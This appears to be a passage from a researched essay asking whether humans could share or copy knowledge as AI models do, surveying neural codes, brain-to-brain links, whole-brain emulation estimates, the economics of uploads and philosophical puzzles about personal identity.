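Artificial networks give stronger evidence that a common code can exist. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues replaced a network's internal numbers for each input with scores, computed from those numbers, for how similar the input was to each of a fixed set of reference inputs. In one network, a new scan might score 0.9 against one reference scan and 0.2 against another. A second network with different internal numbers will often give nearly the same two scores. The researchers could then connect the first half of one network to the second half of another without training them together.

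This method needs the same reference inputs for both networks. In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement for networks that turn texts into lists of numbers. Their program learned to translate one network's lists into another's without seeing the same text in both forms. Its translations had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct lists, where 1 is a perfect match.

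Systems that learn about the same world therefore seem to learn similar relationships between things, even if they store them differently. Brains may do so too, but the evidence is weaker. Haxby and colleagues report that hyperalignment raised the correlation between two people's patterns of similarities within small brain regions only from 0.21 to 0.32. Measurement probably explains part of the gap between brains and AI systems. Engineers can read every number in a network exactly and run it on millions of texts while its weights stay fixed, whereas brain researchers get a few hours of noisy scans from a volunteer whose brain keeps changing.

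A perfect translation still wouldn't give the receiver a new skill. In the example, A's patterns for the two diseases are about 2.2 apart. If a trainee can't tell the diseases apart, the trainee's brain may respond to both with the same pattern, making the distance zero. Rotations keep all distances the same, so no rotation can separate the two responses, and something in the trainee's brain has to change.

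Haxby and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to this. In 2018 Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues worked with people who were afraid of animals such as snakes or spiders. They used hyperalignment to predict, from other people's brain activity, how each participant's brain would respond to a feared animal. Participants then earned rewards whenever their activity came close to the predicted pattern, without seeing the animal or knowing what the pattern meant. Afterward, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. Other people's brain activity had guided a lasting change, but the participants still had to practice for several days and gained no new knowledge about the animals.

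### Where lasting memories are

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that patients keep their old memories even after surgeons cool them so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops. Memories and skills that last for years must therefore be stored in something more permanent than this activity, and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether that is the synapses.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) sets out both sides of the question. Experimenters have used light to erase a movement that mice had learned, by weakening only the synapses that had grown stronger during training. In another experiment, two fear memories shared many neurons, and weakening the synapses for one memory left the other intact. This is hard to explain if the memories were stored in the cells as a whole.

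However, synapses are not very stable. Most of their proteins have a half-life of two to five days, and many of the small spines on which synapses sit in the mouse hippocampus last only a week or two. In a part of the brain that times movements, single cells appear to use an internal mechanism to learn the interval between two signals. One candidate for this mechanism is a set of chemical marks on DNA, which are more durable. The sea slug experiments with RNA also suggest that these marks play a role in memory, because blocking them prevented the effect.

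Learning may change only a few of a neuron's thousands of synapses, and nobody has explained how marks in its nucleus could record which ones. This is the main difficulty with the idea that memories are stored inside the cell. Abraham and colleagues suggest that memories may be stored both inside cells and at synapses, with simple reflexes relying more on whole cells and complex learning more on particular synapses. If so, the cardiologist's skill is probably stored mostly in her synapses.

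The most relevant test for transfer is whether making the same synaptic changes in an untrained animal gives it the same memory. Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that this is possible. The closest attempt restored a fear that the animals had already learned and then lost. Somewhat encouragingly, they also point out that many different sets of synaptic strengths might produce the same response, so the trainee's synapses may not need to match the cardiologist's to lead to the same diagnosis.

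A 2025 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues shows that this question is unsettled. It sampled 33 people who had published on memory traces and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, of whom 230 answered every required question. Most said that lasting memory depends mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but a majority also thought that reading a memory would require the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. When asked what they would need besides a static snapshot of the brain, 46.5% chose recordings of its changing activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

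Respondents gave a median chance of 40% that a working copy of a preserved brain could reproduce the animal's memories with only general data about the species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal. The median respondent expected the first such copy of a human brain around 2125. Specialists in memory traces gave a median chance of 30% that some memories could survive preservation in readable form, compared with 50% among the other respondents, but there were so few specialists that this difference could be chance. The survey had no separate questions about skills and memories of events, so it doesn't show whether experts think the cardiologist's skill at interpreting scans would be easier or harder to read than her memory of a patient.

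### Joining brains and letting them learn

Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest in *Coalescing Minds* that nobody may need to understand the code, because brains could learn it themselves. In what they call mind coalescence, two brains have so many connections between them that each mind can consciously access what the other knows. For example, an economist joined with a physicist might notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

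About 200 to 250 million nerve fibers join the two halves of a human brain. Sotala and Valpola infer that coalescence would need a similar number of connections, "probably at least millions". Their estimate is based on this comparison rather than a calculation, and the true number could be lower. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that one patient still had nearly normal coordination between the halves after surgeons left only about a centimeter of the bridge connecting them, though that remnant probably contains tens of millions of fibers.

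Neuralink's first implant in a person had 1,024 electrodes. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had been doubling about every seven years. If electrodes in people increased at the same rate, reaching a million would take about ten doublings:

1,024 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1 million

10 × 7 years = 70 years

Engineers may well beat that old trend, but they would still need electrodes that both stimulate neurons and record from them, and a way to place those electrodes without destroying the tissue being connected.

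Sotala and Valpola think a direct connection between two people's brains would produce one mind with a single focus of attention, and that each person would lose access to the other's knowledge once the connection ended. They therefore prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works as part of it. A person's brain and exocortex would learn to interpret each other over months or years. Two people whose exocortices used a standard format could then connect immediately, much as strangers can talk if they both know English.

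This depends on three assumptions about the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One is that all its areas use variations of a single learning method, so engineers would need to imitate only one. There is good evidence that the cortex is flexible. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals, that area began to represent what the animals saw. Adults can learn to see in a rough way through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. But much of this flexibility fades with age, since adults who lose the area for color vision don't regain the ability to see color. A shared learning method also doesn't guarantee a shared code, because artificial networks that learn the same way can develop different codes if they start with different weights.

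Another assumption is that neuroscientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information and directs attention. Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory called biased competition, in which brain areas support one another's interpretations and the best-supported one wins. For example, if a blurry shape could be a valve or a shadow, an area that has just recognized the valve's movement would support the valve interpretation. An exocortex would add its own support in the same way. Simulations of this theory reproduce many features of attention, but the theory only explains how one interpretation beats another and doesn't describe what the signals for either look like.

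Sotala and Valpola's case also rests on two broader claims about consciousness that now look less secure. The first is that cutting the connections between the halves of the brain creates two independent minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients with such cuts and found that they could report an object anywhere in view with either hand, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of their visual field. The second is that people become conscious of something when it activates the whole cortical network. In 2025, a large collaboration tested a leading version of this idea and a rival theory, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

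They also assume that the cortex can already move information between its areas, so that memories would gradually spread to an exocortex. As evidence, they cite memories that depend on the hippocampus at first and on the cortex later, and people who function well after slowly losing a lot of brain tissue. But in 2017 Takashi Kitamura, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found that in mice, the cortical cells that later support a fear memory become part of it on the day the mice learn it, and then mature over about two weeks. If human skills work the same way, an exocortex fitted today might help store what the cardiologist learns from now on but lack what she learned in the previous five years. It might gain some of that older knowledge as she used it, because recalling a memory seems to make the brain store it again.

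The flexibility of the cortex is the best supported of the three assumptions, and the most important for a device that has to learn. The proposal's best precedent is the cochlear implant, which needs only 16 to 22 electrodes because its users' brains learn what the unfamiliar signals mean. But those users can check what they hear against lip movements, objects and replies. Someone connected to the cardiologist's exocortex would have to learn what her signals mean by seeing many of the same scans, which might take much of the 500 hours of practice the link was supposed to save.

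### A robot for every synapse

Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, suggest using tiny robots instead of electrodes. The robots would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and settle in every neuron and beside every synapse. They would send their measurements through optical fibers to a supercomputer, and people would get "instantaneous access" to human knowledge online. Martins and colleagues thought this conceivable within 20 to 30 years.

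The proposal is speculation, because almost none of its parts exist. Nobody can build a robot half a cubic micrometer in size that steers itself through a living neuron. The design calls for diamond-like materials assembled in a "nanofactory", which nobody has built either. It also requires a way for about a trillion transport robots to cross the barrier between blood and brain, and a network of fibers with a volume of 30 cubic centimeters inside the head. With one robot for each of the brain's 242 trillion synapses, the robots alone would take up a lot of room:

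242 trillion × 0.5 cubic micrometers ≈ 121 cubic centimeters

That is about 9% of the brain's tissue, just under the 10% that the paper gives as the upper limit for safety.

The robots would measure some 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, but measuring is the easier part of the task. Martins and colleagues explain in detail how the robots would monitor synapses and say very little about which synapses the robots should change to teach someone the piano, one of the paper's examples. As a first proof of "instant learning", they cite an experiment in which people learned to produce a chosen pattern of activity in their visual cortex, but those people trained for days. Martins and colleagues themselves doubt that injecting facts would give people understanding.

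### Twins with connected brains

The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006 with their heads joined, may already have a dense connection between their brains. Brain scans show a band of tissue between their thalami, which relay signals from the senses. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called the band a thalamic bridge.

The journalist Susan Dominus described the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana in The New York Times Magazine in 2011. When the twins were two, doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and electrodes on the first girl's scalp picked up a response over the area that processes vision. The same thing happened when the girls' roles were reversed. But the doctors never published the results, and some neurologists doubted that scalp electrodes could separate the activity of two brains so close together. Dominus also saw Krista gulp juice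 through a straw while Tatiana, who wasn't drinking or looking at her, put a hand to her own chest and said "Whoa!"

Much of the rest comes from the family, who say that each girl can see through the other's eyes and control some of the other's limbs, and that the two can talk silently in their heads. These reports are consistent with the scans, and relatives who live with the twins have had many more chances than doctors to notice such things. But the family hasn't run controlled tests, and two children who are always together can easily pick up on each other's movements and guess each other's thoughts.

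If the reports are right, a living connection can carry sensations between two brains without anyone having decoded them. But the twins' brains grew together from before birth, so their case is weak evidence about whether two adults could learn to use such a link. It also doesn't show that knowledge passes between them. The twins attend the same lessons, so both would know the material without sharing it, just as both rats in the lever experiment had seen the same lever. Even if a teacher whispered to only one twin, the other might hear it through her sister's ears and learn it in the ordinary way. Sharing a sensation also doesn't seem to make the twins react to it the same way. According to the family, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana hates it, and when Krista eats some, Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue.

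## Whole-brain emulation as a way for humans to become copyable

A link between two brains has to fit one person's knowledge into another person's neurons. Whole-brain emulation would avoid this by copying a whole brain into software. Engineers wouldn't need to find a cardiologist's skill among her synapses, because a good enough model of her brain would include everything she knows. A human mind that runs as software is called an upload, and anyone with its file and enough computers could copy it.

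### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation as one that gives them for the same internal reasons. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just like that person, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the memory or report having lost it. Similarly, an AI model that learned to imitate the cardiologist's written reports could still fail on a kind of scan that she would recognize but has never written about.

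Researchers first record when a living animal's neurons fire, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. They then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Newer methods instead swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show the synapses, and dyes can then mark particular proteins. Both approaches destroy the brain. Software traces every neuron from image to image, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two.

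The finished map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how readily each neuron fires. Researchers have to estimate those values from recordings, from the proteins they can see or from similar cells in other animals. Then they run the model, ideally with a simulated body, and compare its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it. A harder test is to switch off the same neurons in the model and in a living animal and see whether behavior changes in the same way. Researchers emulating the cardiologist would have few recordings to compare with, because doctors can record single neurons only in tiny parts of a human brain.

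### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2025 report

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap written at Oxford University after a workshop with neuroscientists and computing experts. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a correct model of the brain at some intermediate level of detail, perhaps cells and synapses, would think as the brain does without modeling every molecule. They also assumed that researchers could come to understand the brain's parts at that level and that computers could run the model. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) took their estimates to mean that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century.

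Zanichelli and colleagues found large advances since then. Microscopes can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, a little over 1% of its brain. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% for the zebrafish and half for the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers also disagree about whether an emulation needs details such as hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

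### Mapped and simulated flies

The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete wiring map of its adult brain. In 2024, a consortium published the map of a female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Correcting the map took some 33 person-years. In September 2026, another team published a map of a male's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

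Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a running model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, lets the total leak away over time and fires if it reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is:

effect = number of synapses × sign × W

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W has the same value throughout the brain. A neuron that receives signals through five exciting synapses and two inhibiting ones therefore gets a net input of 3W. The researchers chose W so that the model reproduced one known reflex, in which sugar-sensing neurons make the fly extend its mouthpart. With W set this way, 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies.

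The wiring alone determines a surprising amount of behavior. But the model leaves out most of the chemistry that changes a fly's state, its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and its connections never change. According to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate human brains. In March 2026, Eon connected a fly brain model to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains, the simulated fly can't form a memory, the ability that matters most for sharing knowledge.

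Other researchers have added a more detailed body. Xu Yue's *Scientists Use Brain Map to Predict Virtual Fly's Movement* (2026), a news report in Chinese, describes a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus presented in November. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and also linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the researchers prompted the model to walk left or right, a group of steering neurons showed much the same pattern of activity as in live flies. Activating those neurons while the model walked forward made it turn.

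But realistic movement can be misleading. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an additional network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. A worm has no legs and its brain contains nothing about walking, but the trained network compensated for this, and the result walked very much like a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found a similar problem in the popular videos that followed the release of the male map. The maker of one video, in which a fly brain plays a rhythm game, admitted that the system had learned only one track and hardly used its visual input. Shiu's results are better evidence than any video because some of them predicted the effects of silencing particular neurons in real flies.

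### From a cubic millimeter of mouse to a human brain

The largest complete sample from a mouse is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons for almost 20 hours in total while the mouse was alive, then imaged the tissue. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked the outgoing fibers of only about 1,700 neurons.

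To see what a human brain would require, suppose that each image point covers 10 nanometers in every direction. A cubic millimeter then has 100,000 points along each side, or 10¹⁵ in all. At two bytes per point, that is 2 petabytes, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters:

1.2 million × 2 petabytes = 2.4 million petabytes = 2.4 zettabytes

The best compression method that Zanichelli and colleagues mention shrinks image data by a factor of 128, which would leave about 19,000 petabytes. Companies could store that much, but it would be very expensive.

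Correcting the map would be harder. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting a sample of human cortex, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum memo whose author made its rough estimates with an AI model. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human corrections about 80-fold, but that would still leave a year's work for nearly two million people. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on tracing software whose output needs almost no correction.

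### Estimates of cost and time

In 2023, a report from the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. The difference comes from PATHFINDER, from swelling the tissue, and from protein labels that give each neuron its own color and make it easier to follow. Schons gives these estimates for working emulations:

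| Emulation | Cost | Date | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | About $100 million | In three to eight years | No figure |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they apply only if the smaller emulations succeed. They are Schons's own judgment after discussions with more than 50 researchers, and Schons doesn't report how many of them agreed. The figures also assume that prices keep falling. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a mapping cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map at $86 billion, not including the cost of building a model from it. For a human map to cost a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron.

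The neuroscientists who answered the survey on memory were much less optimistic, with a median estimate of around 2125. But they were estimating when someone would emulate a particular preserved brain. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. A generic brain wouldn't know how to read heart scans. It would have to go to medical school, but only once, because engineers could then copy it.

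### Why emulation might fail

The economist Robin Hanson gave a general reason to expect whole-brain emulation to succeed in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He argued that each small part of a brain obeys ordinary physics, interacts mainly with its neighbors and has a limited number of states that matter. Brains also keep working despite small disturbances. A good enough model of each part should therefore exist, although finding it may be hard.

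Most serious objections concern the search for that model, especially for the rules by which a brain learns. According to the 2026 memo, most demonstrations keep the connections fixed, like the weights of a released AI model. An upload of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. To discover the rules, researchers would need to watch the same synapses change over hours or days in a living brain, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine each one once. The memo's estimate is roughly $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

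A model can also match today's recordings and still learn wrongly. Suppose one model neuron fires when its input reaches 2 and each active synapse contributes 0.2. Another fires at 1, and each synapse contributes 0.1. Both need ten active synapses:

2 ÷ 0.2 = 10

1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

Testing when the two neurons fire could not tell them apart. But if learning then adds 0.1 to the strength of every synapse, the first neuron needs seven active synapses to fire and the second needs only five. An upload of the cardiologist built from the wrong version might read scans as she does at first, but differently after a few days of learning. The memo compares such errors to the effects of long-term drug use, which can change how people learn and feel without making them incoherent.

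Skeptics often mention the worm *C. elegans*, since biologists have had its wiring map for about 40 years and still have no convincing emulation. Schons attributes this to a lack of recordings of neural activity. A crawling worm swings its head so fast that microscopes lose track of its neurons, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of them. This explains the failure without showing that emulation is impossible. But the same problem would remain for humans, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would have to work out how each cell behaves from its structure and proteins alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

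Learning from one brain may not help much with another. Google researchers and their colleagues recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and trained a network to predict their activity. Training it first on two other fish didn't improve its predictions, though this was only one early attempt. With people, a mistake would also be permanent. If engineers found out later that they should have stained a person's brain for one more protein, they couldn't go back and do it, because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

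### Two copies after a week apart

If the engineers succeed anyway, an upload's connections and their current state would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, by the memo's estimate. Today's systems for sending AI weights reach a terabyte a second, and at that speed copying 4 petabytes would take a little over an hour. The new copy would read medical scans exactly as the cardiologist did when the engineers scanned her brain, with no further training. People who upload would therefore match AI models on how faithful their copies are and how much those copies still have to learn.

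Copying a brain wouldn't by itself let the copies share what they learn afterwards. Suppose one copy spends a week in a clinic for rare heart-muscle diseases while another works with pacemakers. Each now knows things the other doesn't. Because they started from the same brain, they resemble two specialist AI models with a common base, which engineers can sometimes merge, though merging sometimes ruins them. Combining what the copies learned could be difficult because what each learns on Friday changes a network already altered from Monday to Thursday, and the other copy's network has changed in different ways.

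A small example shows why nobody could simply add up the changes. A signal passes through two synapses in a row, and each multiplies it by its strength:

response = first strength × second strength

Both strengths start at 1, and the right response to a new kind of scan is 2. One copy learns this by doubling the first strength, and the other, if it also sees such scans, learns it by doubling the second.

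| Who learned the response | Result of adding the changes | Result of averaging the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| Only one copy | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Adding two copies' synaptic changes together works if only one copy learned a response, but makes the change twice as large as it should be if both did. Averaging the changes comes close if both copies learned the response, but loses half of the change if only one did. A program that merged two uploads would have to handle this problem at trillions of synapses without knowing which case applied to each one.

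Brains also grow new synapses and remove old ones, whereas ordinary AI training doesn't add or remove connections. A synapse that one copy of an upload grows may have no counterpart in another copy, so there is nothing to average it with. If an upload's neurons also change their responses over time, as mouse neurons do, the copies would diverge even while doing the same work.

Uploads would have some advantages over living brains here. Engineers could show both copies the same thousand scans and read every neuron without noise, making it much easier to map one copy's activity onto the other's. They could merge the copies every night, before the two had changed much, just as DiLoCo periodically merges copies of an AI model. Or they could hold most of the brain fixed and put new learning in a small added network, like an adapter. This would make the lessons easier to exchange, but someone who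 learned only this way might no longer learn as the cardiologist did.

Another possibility is to record everything one copy sees and hears and replay it to the other. The memo suggests that uploads could run up to about five times faster than people, so replaying a week would take 34 hours. With a thousand copies, though, each would have 999 other weeks to catch up on:

999 weeks ÷ 5 ≈ 200 weeks

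That is nearly four years of replay for one week of work. The copies could also talk to each other and write notes, but people already share knowledge that way.

### Hanson's argument about wages

A society could gain a lot from copying without merging anyone. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is approached by someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it had to start out with a loan for its hardware. As long as contract lawyers earn more than such a copy needs, she or someone like her will agree to another. The number of lawyers rises and their wages fall until another copy isn't worth making. A few willing uploads could supply the whole market even if most refused.

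In an interview, Hanson told Gizmodo what the wage would then have to cover. Leaving out a small allowance for competition between similar workers, it is:

wage = cost of hardware + cost of training ÷ number of copies

If the computers for one upload cost $20,000 a year, and the $1 million cost of training a cardiologist is split among 10,000 copies, each copy would need to earn about $20,100 in its first year to cover its costs. A human cardiologist could hardly compete with that. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise, and people who owned shares or land could live well without wages.

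The argument fails at present costs. The memo estimates that one upload running at normal speed would need about 20,000 AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. Even if the upload ran five times as fast for the same $40,000, each hour of its work would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an experienced professional. The price would have to fall 40-fold before uploads could take that person's job, and much further before wages approached subsistence. Cheaper chips could eventually lower the price that far, but many of the improvements that make AI cheaper wouldn't help, because engineers can't redesign an emulated brain as freely as an AI model.

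The order of events also matters, because Hanson assumed in 1994 that brain scanning would succeed before human-level AI arrived, making uploads the cheapest skilled workers. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best brain emulation is of a fly and can't remember anything. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes much the same argument about AI as Hanson made about uploads. If the supply of digital workers grows much faster than that of factories, railways and other equipment, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. Hanson's reasoning may turn out to be right about AI systems without ever applying to uploads.

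The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), on Econlib, disputed a related claim in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that an economy of uploads might double every month. Caplan expected zoning laws, scarce resources and jobs that only biological people could do to slow this growth. If such bottlenecks made computers scarce, there would be fewer uploads and wages would hold up better. If they limited everything except computers, many uploads would compete to use the same few factories, and wages would fall faster.

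Hanson also described how uploads might protect their pay. All the copies of the best contract lawyer might agree to limit their numbers, as a monopoly limits supply. That would work only until an equally good lawyer outside the group agreed to unlimited copying, or someone stole a copy.

### Shulman's teams that act as one

Copies might go much further than agreeing on prices. Shulman argued that competition would favor what he called superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group. Suppose engineers save the cardiologist's state on a morning when she is rested and alert. Whenever a scan arrives, they start a copy from that state, let it read the scan and then delete it, so a rested and alert copy reads every scan. Shulman thought this could raise productivity on short tasks several times over, because people spend so much of their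 time tired, distracted or asleep.

A group like this could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the copy that learned best and start the next round from it. The group could trust its members because engineers could test the saved state thoroughly and each copy would run too briefly for its loyalties to change. Shulman suggested that such copies could staff a police force or inspect another country's weapons, which might help enforce treaties but could also support a permanent dictatorship.

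This arrangement avoids the merging problem by discarding most of what the copies learn. If a hundred copies each read scans for an hour and engineers then delete the copies, whatever they noticed is lost unless they wrote it down. The engineers can save one copy as the new starting point, but they can't combine all hundred. Hanson made this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that a group that allows only brief copies of one mind would innovate less, and that copies adapted to different jobs would do each job better than a copy that was average at all of them. But there may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind.

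Hanson also doubted that copies would need shared values to cooperate. Contracts and property rights already let strangers work together, and uploads could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy was made. In nature and in business, loyalty is strong in small groups and weaker in large ones, which suggests it becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. Hanson accepted that many workers in one trade might be copies of a single well-trained upload and that this would help them cooperate somewhat.

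Caplan expected employers to copy the most humble and hardworking people they could find. This gives Shulman more support, because devoted teams would be easier to assemble. A society of uploads would then also preserve the knowledge and character of a small and unusual group of people.

### Who would catch up with AI

Uploading would help the people who did it. A cardiologist who stayed biological would still need years in a clinic to learn what an uploaded colleague could give to a thousand copies in a day. She could ask an upload for advice, but she can already ask an AI model. Few people could upload at first in any case. The memo cites a forecast of about 40 million top AI chips in the world at the end of 2026. If people used them for nothing else, they could run this many uploads:

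40 million ÷ 20,000 = 2,000

Those 2,000 would still have human minds. At five times normal speed, an upload would take about an hour and a half to read the cardiology textbook, far longer than a language model would. The upload would also get bored, forget things and concentrate on one problem at a time. The 20,000 chips that ran it could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. Engineers might try to improve uploads, but each attempt would be an experiment on a person. Shulman thought a few of many attempted changes would succeed, but he expected most to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

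AI developers could meanwhile use the same discoveries. To build an emulation that learned properly, researchers would have to understand, at least at the level of cells, how the brain learns so much from so few words. A company could then build the useful learning rules into an AI system without the fatigue or slow reading. According to the memo, emulation research probably won't speed up AI much, and $100 million spent on it now would bring advanced AI forward by an estimated one day or so. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, however, argues that research toward emulation would probably harm humanity, even though a finished upload might share human values. If the research revealed a better way to learn, an AI company could use it in a new model and make many copies of it, while people would still have to upload one brain at a time.

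## Thought experiments about who would gain from copying or joining minds

Suppose engineers could copy the cardiologist's mind or join it to a colleague's. Hospitals would then have as much of her skill as they could afford to run, but it isn't clear that people would have caught up with AI. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to think as fast and as well as machines will probably have to give up their biological brains altogether. If the cardiologist survives that change, she gains the abilities of a digital mind. If it kills her and leaves a copy with her memories, only the copy has caught up with AI.

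Philosophers study such questions by describing an imaginary case, asking what we would say about it, and changing one detail to see whether our answer changes. This can show that two of our beliefs conflict, but not that anyone could build the imagined machine. Chalmers, for example, assumes a perfect software copy to ask whether it would be conscious. Our intuitions may also be poor guides, because people formed their idea of a person in a world where nobody divides or merges.

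### One person who becomes two

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an accident that destroys his body but not his brain. Surgeons divide the brain and put one half into each of his two identical brothers, whose own brains no longer work. Both patients wake up with Parfit's character and seem to remember his life. The story assumes that either half could support his character and memories alone, which probably isn't true of most brains.

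If only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that Parfit had survived, since people have lived on after losing half of their brain. It would be strange if a second success killed him. But he can't be both patients:

if patient A = Parfit and Parfit = patient B, then patient A = patient B

One of them may be asleep in Rome while the other has lunch in Paris, so they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other.

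Parfit concluded that he would be neither patient, but that this would be about as good as surviving. He thought that what matters is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits with the right kind of cause, which he called relation R. A person can stand in relation R to two future people, even though she can be identical to only one. If Parfit is right, the cardiologist has about as much reason to care about what happens to each of her future copies as about her own old age.

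### Three ways to upload a person

Chalmers applies similar reasoning to software. In destructive uploading, engineers destroy a brain by scanning it, while in nondestructive uploading the brain keeps working. In gradual uploading, each tiny device learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it, until the whole brain runs on a computer.

A thought experiment about nondestructive uploading suggests that a person wouldn't survive being uploaded. Engineers scan a man called Dave without harming his brain, which leaves BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, DigiDave would be the same, so it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave.

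The gradual case suggests the opposite. Devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month's change seems large enough to kill him, and if he is the same person after each one, he is the same person at the end. Anyone who disagrees can consider smaller steps, but must eventually say that replacing a single neuron can kill, although we all lose neurons without dying. If Dave can survive the process over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and an instant replacement is only slightly faster.

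These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers, like Parfit, thinks the best answer to the first is that Dave divides. He thinks the best answer to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans toward thinking people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it and considers gradual uploading the safest.

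Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of 931 professional philosophers, 38% leaned toward calling this survival and 31% toward calling it death. In a 2020 edition that included a question about uploading, just over half leaned toward calling it death and just over a quarter toward calling it survival.

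### What the original person gains

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, explains how a copy could be exactly like someone without being that person. Two people may read the same novel at the same pace, so absorbed that they have identical thoughts, and still be two readers. Similarly, an upload might think, feel and remember just as the cardiologist does and still be someone else. If a destructive scan had killed her, she would gain nothing from the upload having her career.

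Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares uploading to faxing a letter, which sends the text and leaves the paper where it was. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content if other copies survive, but copies wouldn't make up for a painter's burned canvas. Goldwater argues that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind is like the novel, a pattern that can exist in many places. If it is, one person could exist in as many copies as a book, each with an equal claim to be that person. Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are like this.

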